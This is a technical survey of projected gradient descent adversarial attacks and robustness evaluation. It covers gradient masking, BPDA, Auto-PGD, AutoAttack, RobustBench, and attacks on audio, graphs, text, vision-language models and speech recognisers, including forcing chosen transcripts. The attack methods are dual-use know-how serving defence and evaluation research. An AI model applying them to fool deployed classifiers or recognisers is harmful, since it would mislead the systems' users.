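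Training on FGSM examples gave no robustness to PGD at these budgets, much as Kurakin's one-step training had failed against an iterative attack. The networks also did poorly on clean images. FGSM computes a single point per image, and training lowers the loss at that point. The network can do this by changing its gradient at the original image so that FGSM steps to a harmless point, while the loss stays high at other points within the budget that PGD can still reach. When the budget is small, the loss is often close to linear throughout, so FGSM and PGD end up at nearly the same point and FGSM training is a reasonable substitute for PGD training.

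### How far the conjecture reaches

Agreement among 100,000 runs does little to rule out rare, much higher peaks. If PGD could reach such a peak from only one starting point in a million, all 100,000 runs would miss it with a probability of about 90%. The fraction could easily be much smaller in high dimensions, since a region covering half the allowed range in each of 784 pixels fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the allowed volume. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger losses may exist, but claim that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

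Every restart also has PGD's weaknesses. If a model's gradients are useless throughout the allowed range of perturbations, a problem called gradient masking, every run stalls and the final losses can cluster at a low value. The conjecture also doesn't cover gradient-free attacks, one of which did much better than PGD on a digit classifier.

The evidence also covered only two datasets of small images, a few networks and mainly the L∞ norm. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when the perturbation budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. The network remained accurate under L2 budgets as large as 4.5, but this was also measured with PGD.

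PGD became the standard anyway, probably as much because the defence held up well against attacks as because of the conjecture. Mądry's group published their code and invited others to attack their networks. In 2019, when researchers were breaking most new defences soon after publication, Carlini and colleagues still counted these networks among the strongest known. PGD also takes little code and has few settings, so different groups could run roughly the same test.

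### The 2019 evaluation guidelines

The guidelines, which Carlini wrote with Mądry, Goodfellow, Kurakin and others, recommend Mądry's PGD as the starting point for L∞ budgets and an attack by Carlini and Wagner for L2. They warn against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors designed it to illustrate the linearity of networks and never meant it as a strong test. Testing only with the attack used in training is also risky, because the model may have adapted to that attack. Testing with the basic iterative method as well as PGD adds almost nothing, because the two are so similar.

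Existing attacks are only a starting point because researchers tuned them and their default settings on older defences. A new defence may therefore defeat an attack at those settings without being robust. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to work out why an attack might fail on the defence they are testing and to change the attack to address that. They call this an adaptive attack and consider tests without one to be of very limited use.

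The guidelines suggest checking the number of steps by doubling it and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. With a budget of 8 out of 255 and steps of 1, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. Hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. The guidelines also advise trying random starts, and mention that at least ten have worked well in earlier research.

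Several checks can expose a broken attack without any knowledge of the true robust accuracy:

- Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random search.
- With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

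Mądry and colleagues had already used the last check to identify a flawed result in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That accuracy is impossible against a competent attacker.

Carlini and colleagues also want evaluators to combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 80, each leaves an accuracy of 50%. But an attacker who can try both fools 80 images, so the accuracy to report is 20%.

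The guidelines describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is more useful for finding flaws in an evaluation than for confirming that it is sound. A useless defence could pass every item, and Mądry's networks did not satisfy all of them.

### Moving the attack to other data

Nothing in PGD is specific to images. It needs a loss with a usable gradient with respect to the input, a set of allowed inputs that is easy to project onto, and a perturbation budget small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Audio meets the first two requirements with almost no changes, and Carlini and colleagues describe it as the type of data most similar to images, with many coordinates that vary nearly continuously.

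Speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, is the easiest case because it is ordinary classification. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) applied FGSM, iterative attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack directly to the waveform, with L∞ budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2. The undefended system averaged 52% accuracy under attack, and their best defence raised this to 93%. The undefended system did much worse than its average against the stronger attacks. Its accuracy must have been below 10% against the basic iterative method with budgets above 0.001, because the defence added more than 90 percentage points.

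A speech enhancement model takes a noisy recording and outputs cleaner speech, for instance in a hearing aid, rather than a class. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make such models output a different sentence. They used 150 PGD steps with an L2 projection to minimise the squared difference between the model's output and a recording of the attacker's sentence. They also scaled the gradient to keep the perturbation in parts of the sound where listeners would be less likely to notice it.

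The attack's success was measured by the word error rate (WER) between Whisper's transcript of the output and the attacker's sentence, so a low WER means the attack worked. At one setting of the budget and the audibility limit, the WER was 20% for a model that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech and 80% for a diffusion model with the same underlying network design. The diffusion model builds its output through many small denoising steps with fresh random noise.

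Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from its random noise. In attacks without a budget, holding the random noise fixed lowered the WER from 47% to 27%. The 2019 guidelines recommend that attackers average over several random draws in such cases, but Makarov and colleagues don't describe doing this. An attack that used averaging might reduce the model's advantage.

### Graphs and text

Projected gradient descent is harder to apply to graphs because their inputs are discrete. A graph neural network can, for example, sort research papers by topic using the citations between them, and the attacker adds or removes these links. A link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't change it by a small amount.

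Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave every possible link a variable s, where 1 means changing the link and 0 means leaving it alone, and let s take any value in between. The budget limits the sum of these variables. After each gradient step, the projection clips every value to between 0 and 1. If the clipped values add up to more than the budget, the projection instead subtracts the same amount μ from every unclipped value and then clips the results. A quick numerical search finds the μ that makes the final sum equal to the budget.

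For example, suppose the values are (1.2, 0.7, 0.4, −0.1) and the budget is one change. Clipping alone gives (1, 0.7, 0.4, 0), which adds up to 2.1. Subtracting 0.45 before clipping gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which adds up to 1. At the end, the attacker treats these values as probabilities, so the first link has a 75% chance of changing and the second has a 25% chance. Xu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of changes this way and kept the most damaging one that stayed within the budget.

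On Cora, a standard citation graph, changing up to 5% of the links raised the share of misclassified papers from 18.2% to 28.0%. An older greedy attack reached 25.2%. Adversarial training also worked on graphs, lowering the error under attack to 22.0% and leaving the error on the original graph almost unchanged at 18.1%.

The number of variables grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph of 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible links and a graph of a million nodes has about 500 billion. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) therefore optimises over random blocks of links instead of all links at once. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) applies the same relaxation to a newer family of graph models.

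The set-up of a test can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments in which the attacker had to compute changes on a substitute model. With one change per target node, PGD fooled a standard network on 29.3% of its targets in Cora, compared with 26.3% to 32.1% for the other established attacks and 13.2% for a simple baseline without gradients. Ngo and colleagues found that earlier studies had often included too few well-connected nodes among their targets, which makes an attack look stronger because these nodes are harder to attack.

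*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out a second problem with text, which is that a small change is hard to define. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word but also changes the correct answer. A limit on the number of changed words is easy to enforce, but it doesn't preserve the meaning.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) aims to be an equivalent of PGD for text. One set of continuous variables selects which positions to change, and another selects the replacements from candidates that a language model considers plausible. The attack samples actual words from these variables to compute the loss, and a further term penalises unnatural sentences. It succeeded 93.5% of the time against BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews, compared with 82.8% to 86.6% for five earlier attacks. The plausible candidates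 and the fluency term make a change of meaning less likely but cannot rule it out, so these success rates are harder to interpret than those for images with a small L∞ budget.

### Two tests of vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures are easy to attack in principle, because the picture is an ordinary continuous input. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins the CLIP image encoder to a language model. They ran 100 steps of a stronger PGD variant, raised the loss on several correct answers in turn, and added targeted attacks. Accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 74.5% to 2.9% with a budget of 2/255, and to zero with 4/255.

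They also used PGD to retrain the encoder without labels. PGD altered each image to push the encoder's output as far as possible from the original encoder's output for the clean image, and training then reduced that distance. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA answered 68.3% of the questions correctly on clean images and 30.5% under attack at 4/255.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, reported much milder damage from plain PGD. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B fell only from 87.4% to 80.4% at 2/255. It still scored 67.4% at 128/255, a budget that lets the attacker turn any picture grey, and 51.4% at 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision scored 36.2% at 2/255, 33.0% at 8/255, 36.2% at 16/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, so its score was slightly higher at the largest of these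 budgets than at the smallest.

An attacker who can substitute any picture should do far better than 51.4%, and a budget 64 times larger should reduce a model's accuracy. By the standards of the 2019 guidelines, these results are signs of a weak attack, although accuracy need not fall to zero on a grey image, because some questions are easy to guess without the picture, and a difference of three points on 500 questions may be chance. Fox and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps, and the loss in their update formula depends on the picture and the question but not on the correct answer. Their suggestion that Llama's architecture or larger training set makes it more robust than LLaVA therefore has little support. Llama's clean score was 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% that Meta reports, which also suggests a problem with the set-up, as Fox and colleagues partly acknowledge.

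## Where plain PGD misleads and how it was strengthened, 2018–2026

Gradient masking can make a weak model look robust to PGD. The model's gradients are zero, random or wrong, so PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), examines nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers had argued that they resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The exceptions were the adversarial training of Mądry's group and a variant of it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets that the designers had chosen.

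### Three ways to lose the gradient

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, which Athalye and colleagues call "shattered gradients". Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.64 and 0.641 both become 0.6, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real rounding in the forward pass but treats the pixel as unchanged by it in the backward pass. Rounding moves a pixel only slightly, so the classifier's gradient at 0.6 is a fair guide to which direction to move the pixel from 0.64. If that gradient is positive, three steps of 0.005 bring the pixel to 0.655, which rounds to 0.7 and changes the classifier's input.

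For other steps, the attacker can use any smooth function that stays close to the real one in the backward pass. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well makes the attack far weaker or useless. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA cut this to 30%, while Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoded network was less robust because it had trained against a weaker attack. The original evaluation already contained a warning sign, because a black-box attack using adversarial examples computed on a different model lowered accuracy to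 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

Other defences add randomness, such as by randomly resizing the image, and the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over Transformation addresses this by averaging the gradients from several draws at every step. This works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time, the average of ten draws 62%, and the average of 100 draws 84%.

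The random-resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizings. They dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy to zero by averaging over freshly drawn resizings, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Gradients can also vanish or explode if a defence runs a long loop before classifying, because backpropagating through the loop is like backpropagating through a very deep network. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for an image that resembles the input among those a generative network can produce, then classifies that image instead. The attacker can avoid the gradient problem by searching over the generator's inputs rather than over pixels. Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce, which the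 loop should leave unchanged, so the attacker can omit the loop from the gradient calculation.

This attack would have defeated a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The real version's loop is imprecise and alters even images it should leave unchanged, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the handwritten digits, so they counted the defence as only partly broken.

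### Confident models and the cross-entropy loss

Gradients can disappear even in a network without any of these features. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for every class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the loss for the correct class y is

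∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ

Each score's gradient is multiplied by a weight, which is p_y − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for each wrong one. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the weights are close to 0.

If a model gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The weights are then −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, which are large enough for PGD to use. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's answer to any input, so its adversarial examples are the same, but the larger of the two wrong probabilities falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷.

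Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Weights too small to represent become exactly zero, so the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD stops moving. In exact arithmetic, small weights would not matter for an L∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs.

Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy loss overstated the robustness of some published defences. One CIFAR-10 network was 81.3% accurate on clean images and 78.9% accurate under this attack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much stronger, and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the gap between scores, reduced accuracy to 40.2%. Another network was 85.7% accurate under PGD with cross-entropy, the highest of any CIFAR-10 network in the study, but only about 0.5% accurate with the Carlini–Wagner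 loss.

The Carlini–Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1 it is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying every score by 100, or adding 50 to each, leaves it at −0.67. It becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong answer. On average the two losses performed about equally well, but in the worst case the Carlini–Wagner loss left 21 points more robust accuracy than DLR, while DLR was never more than 5 points behind.

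### Auto-PGD

The other fault is the fixed step size, and adding iterations does little to help if that size is badly chosen. In the two-coordinate example above, steps of 0.04 almost reached the peak of the loss and then jumped away from it. Croce and Hein saw a similar problem on real networks when they ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss soon levelled off below the best achievable value for all but extremely small steps, which reached no higher a loss in the end.

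Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves the user only the number of steps to choose:

1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, which is the full width of an L∞ budget.
2. Compute the usual PGD update and project it. Move 75% of the way to that point, add 25% of the previous move (the momentum), and project again.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
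5. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
6. After halving, go back to the best point found and continue from there.

The large early steps explore the whole budget, and momentum makes them less likely to reverse direction. The checkpoints are closer together later, when the attack is refining one good point. If every checkpoint halves the step size, the final step size is 1/256 of the initial one.

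### AutoAttack

Different attacks often fail on different images, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into a fixed test called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, an existing attack that uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
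- Square Attack, an existing black-box method that searches at random without any gradients, with 5,000 queries.

A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The user does not need to tune any of them. With 100 steps per run, the three gradient attacks together take up to 1,900 steps per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly from papers at recent conferences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

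In the one case where AutoAttack did not improve on the original evaluation, it came within 0.03 points of it. That evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. A PGD-style attack can thus match AutoAttack, but it needs much more computation.

The ensemble includes Square Attack for networks whose gradients mislead all the other attacks. One such network kept only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump abruptly as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, and the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and to 8.0% in a longer run on 500 images.

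AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but for a few networks a proof also gives a lower bound. The most robust network for handwritten digits in the study has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. The best standard PGD attack with cross-entropy loss measured 94.98%. Networks trained so that their robustness can be proven may be unusually easy to attack thoroughly, so AutoAttack's bound could be looser for other networks.

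### The 2017 conjecture under stronger attacks

Mądry's group had conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein tested the group's public networks, which makes it possible to check:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Best of six PGD settings, cross-entropy | 90.29% | 44.81% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 89.40% | 44.56% |
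| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The conjecture holds up very well on CIFAR-10. Three years of work on attacks, including four methods and a new loss, lowered accuracy by less than one point more than a well-tuned PGD did. On the digits, Auto-PGD also gained less than a point over PGD.

The strongest single attack on the digits, however, was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It beat the gradient attacks even though it needs no access to the model's weights. This does not refute a conjecture that covers only gradient attacks.

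The conjecture also doesn't extend to networks in general. The network that kept 85.7% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy lost nearly all of it under PGD with another loss, even though both attacks use only gradients. Resistance to PGD is good evidence of robustness for Mądry's networks because training on PGD examples left them with informative gradients. For a network with a different defence, evaluators first have to show that its gradients are informative.

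### Adaptive attacks and RobustBench

Designers can build defences that happen to defeat a fixed test, so the 2019 guidelines recommend adaptive attacks. But adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used better adaptive attacks to break recent defences whose designers had already tried their own.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues combine the two approaches in a public ranking of defences. They run AutoAttack on every network, accept results from adaptive attacks, and rank each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. To keep the AutoAttack results meaningful, they admit only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop. These conditions largely exclude the three kinds of masking that Athalye's group described.

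In April 2026, the top entry on the list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Mądry's network ranked 79th of 99, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. No entry on the list was newer than 2024.

The second-placed entry shows why adaptive attacks are still necessary. MeanSparse is an operation that someone can add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Its designers added it to the top network, and AutoAttack then measured 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. Auto-PGD with BPDA brought the figure down to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on two other networks in the rankings:

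| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, gradient masking accounted for the whole improvement. The error was larger for a network with a "neural ODE" block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but 64.20% when the test also included adversarial examples made on the network it was based on.

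For ordinary adversarially trained networks, however, newer attacks barely change the measured robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the top network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, or by one image in 10,000, according to RobustBench. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list also includes a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, for which AutoAttack measured 32.64%.

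Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still gives MeanSparse's superseded figure of 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This does not affect the study's main finding, which is about accuracy on clean images. On these images, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

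### Tuned and untuned PGD

Croce and Hein's direct comparison suggests that PGD can be nearly as effective as Auto-PGD, despite AutoAttack's success against published results. They gave PGD the same number of steps and restarts as Auto-PGD on 43 networks and tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 networks, but usually by a small margin.

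Changing the loss mattered more. Using the Carlini–Wagner loss with the same version of PGD lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, to 50.42%, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8. About two thirds of the 4.4 points comes from the two networks described above whose cross-entropy gradients vanish. For most of the others, the choice of loss made little difference.

A bad choice of step size or loss can overstate a single network's robustness by more than the averages indicate. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. PGD with cross-entropy and steps of ε/4 left 69.1%, so an evaluator using those settings would have confirmed the claim. Steps of 2ε left 61.0% with cross-entropy and 35.2% with the DLR loss, while AutoAttack left 26.9%. Steps that large work badly on most networks, but Croce and Hein suggest that on networks with masked gradients they turn PGD into a kind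 of informed random search.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks at their default settings. The researchers collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and allowed each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if, for every image, its perturbation is as small as the smallest that any attack found. Under an L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 98.5%, the basic iterative method 95.1% and PGD 93.6%. No attack that came first in any category used a fixed step size.

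PGD and Auto-PGD differ by five points in this test, but implementations of Auto-PGD differ from each other by far more. On CIFAR-10, the original code scored 97.5% and the ART library's version scored 77.5%. ART ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed passes too early. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, and the two used different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) concludes from this benchmark that evaluators need to audit an attack's code before they rely on its results.

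When a network has informative gradients and the evaluator has tried more than one loss and several step sizes and has used restarts, better attacks typically lower the robust accuracy measured with PGD by only a percentage point or two. With default settings on an unfamiliar defence, PGD can overestimate robust accuracy by anywhere from nothing to more than 80 points, and the evaluator cannot tell by how much from the measured accuracy alone.

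## Adapting the attack to speech recognition, 2017–2021

An attacker running PGD on an image classifier needs only the cross-entropy loss on one label. A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, and its training transcripts usually don't record when each word begins. The loss an attacker can use therefore depends on how the recogniser matches audio to text.

### Four kinds of recogniser and their losses

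Most recognisers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames and computing how strong each frequency is in each one. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) used 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds and 80 frequency bands in each. At those settings, a ten-second clip becomes about 1,000 frames, or 80,000 numbers.

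A hybrid recogniser combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a chain of states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound. The network estimates the probability of every state in each frame, and a separate search uses a pronunciation dictionary and a grammar to find the most likely words. The network's loss is per-frame cross-entropy, which requires a correct state for every frame, and a transcript doesn't provide these. Developers obtain them by forced alignment, an algorithm that finds the best match between a recording and a given text. An attacker can run the same algorithm with a false text to get target states. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues did this against Kaldi, a widely used hybrid toolkit, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018).

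A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model labels each frame with a character or a blank. To get the text, it merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, gives the example of the word "team" spread over eight frames. If "–" stands for a blank, both "– – t – e a m m" and "t – e – – a – m" give "team", and so do 493 other sequences. The loss is minus the logarithm of their total probability:

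L = −ln Σ_q Π_t P(q_t | x)

Here q runs over all the sequences of frame labels that give the correct text, and q_t is the label of frame t. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing the sequences.

An encoder-decoder model encodes the audio and then writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a character. The probability of each token depends on the audio and on the tokens before it:

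L = −Σ_u ln P(y_u | x, y₁, …, y_{u−1})

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. According to Li, developers usually also train the encoder of such models with a CTC loss, which gives an attacker two losses to choose from.

A transducer also takes earlier tokens into account, but it processes the audio in order, and at each step it either outputs a token or moves to the next frame. It can therefore transcribe while someone is still speaking, and Li describes it as the most popular end-to-end design in industry. *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* (2025) explains that the transducer loss, like the CTC loss, covers all possible alignments between audio and text.

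Lu and colleagues used the same algorithm to attack a CTC model, an encoder-decoder and a transducer, with each model's own training loss as the attack loss.

### From the loss back to the waveform

Backpropagation through the network gives the gradient with respect to the spectrogram, but the attacker has to change the waveform. Some earlier attackers altered the features and then tried to reconstruct audio from them. But neighbouring frames share samples, so an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any waveform. Schönherr and colleagues avoided this problem by backpropagating through the feature extraction too. Every step of the extraction is differentiable, so the attacker can treat it as extra layers at the front of the network.

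For a frame of N samples, let X_k be the output of the Fourier transform at frequency k, and let φ_k be its phase. If the features are the logarithms of the magnitudes, then

∂ ln|X_k| / ∂x_n = cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) / |X_k|

The attacker multiplies this by the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature and adds up the results over all frequencies and every frame that contains the sample. With Lu and colleagues' settings, each sample away from the ends of the clip is in two or three frames.

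The division by |X_k| makes the feature far more sensitive at quiet frequencies than at loud ones. A small change in a sample can move the feature 1,000 times as far at a frequency of magnitude 0.01 as at one of magnitude 10. The slope also changes quickly as a quiet frequency gets louder, so the gradient at the original recording poorly predicts the effect of a large step.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner tried FGSM on DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. At first, the loss on their chosen sentence fell faster along the FGSM direction than along the direction of a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off, and the recogniser never output the sentence. They attributed the failure to the feature extraction and the many rounds of the recurrent network. FGSM could still cause arbitrary errors, but with more distortion than an iterative attack.

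### Why the attacker cannot use word error rate directly

An attacker who wants to disrupt transcription would ideally maximise the word error rate (WER). But WER counts whole words, and a tiny change to one audio sample almost always leaves the transcript unchanged. The gradient of WER is therefore zero almost everywhere, and WER jumps where the transcript does change.

PGD maximises the training loss as a differentiable substitute for the word error rate (WER), so it can favour a perturbation that causes fewer errors. Suppose an encoder-decoder gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.9. One perturbation reduces a single word's probability to one in a billion and leaves the other nine unchanged. This raises the loss from 1.1 to 21.7 and the WER to 10%. Another reduces the probability of all ten words to 0.2, with a wrong word at 0.5 in each position. This raises the loss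 to only 16.1, but the WER to 100%.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, point out that nobody has shown that the CTC loss reliably tracks WER. Their alternative multiplies the WER of the current output ŷ by a smooth factor:

L = P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) × WER(ŷ, y)

where g is the model's score for a text and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. WER is a constant in the gradient calculation, and the gradient comes from the scores. When the model strongly prefers the wrong text, the probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to the actual WER.

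Cisse and colleagues compared the CTC and Houdini losses on a CTC recogniser with a normal WER of 12%. At their smallest budget, the CTC loss raised WER to 20%, while Houdini raised it to about 46%. As with image classifiers, changing the loss can matter more than refining the PGD step.

### Decoding and correct-prefix input

The loss also does not depend on how the recogniser picks its final text. The simplest method for a CTC model is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely label in each frame. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the model gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three sequences give the text "a", with a total probability of 0.64, but greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing. Beam search keeps several candidates and adds up the probabilities of sequences that produce the same text, so it can find "a".

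An attack can also succeed while the loss is still high. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, DeepSpeech output the target sentence once the loss fell below 10. The sentence's total probability could then be as low as one in 22,000, but DeepSpeech could still output it because the remaining probability was spread over a huge number of other texts.

Beam search makes discrete choices about which candidates to keep, so attackers generally leave it out of the gradient and use it only to check the result. A perturbation that works with greedy decoding may then fail under beam search. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) notes that DeepSpeech normally uses a beam width of 500, which makes its output more robust. The paper's attack was on a version set to greedy decoding, an easier target.

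Encoder-decoder models add another mismatch. To compute the loss, the attacker feeds the decoder the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have output others. In real use, the decoder receives its own output. If an untargeted attack on "stop the car" makes the model transcribe "stop" as "drop", the decoder chooses its second word after "drop", while the loss measured the probability of "the" after "stop". One early error can therefore lead to others that the gradient did not account for, and the WER may be much higher than expected from the loss.

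In a targeted attack, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the target sentence. If every target token is the most likely one after the tokens before it, greedy decoding outputs the target exactly, but beam search may output a different text with a higher combined probability. Suppose the target's first two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, for a combined probability of 0.25. A text whose first two tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 has a combined probability of 0.36, so beam search ranks it higher.

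If the model doesn't output the first target token, the probabilities calculated for the later ones no longer describe what it will write. Olivier and Raj found the first token especially hard to force in Whisper, so they doubled its weight in the loss. For a ten-token sentence, this raises the token's share of the total weight from 10% to 18%.

### Why a chosen sentence is harder to force

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong transcript, but a targeted one has to get every token right. If each of ten tokens independently had a 90% chance of matching the target, the whole sentence would match only about 35% of the time. Cisse and colleagues managed to steer their recogniser only towards sentences that sounded similar to the original.

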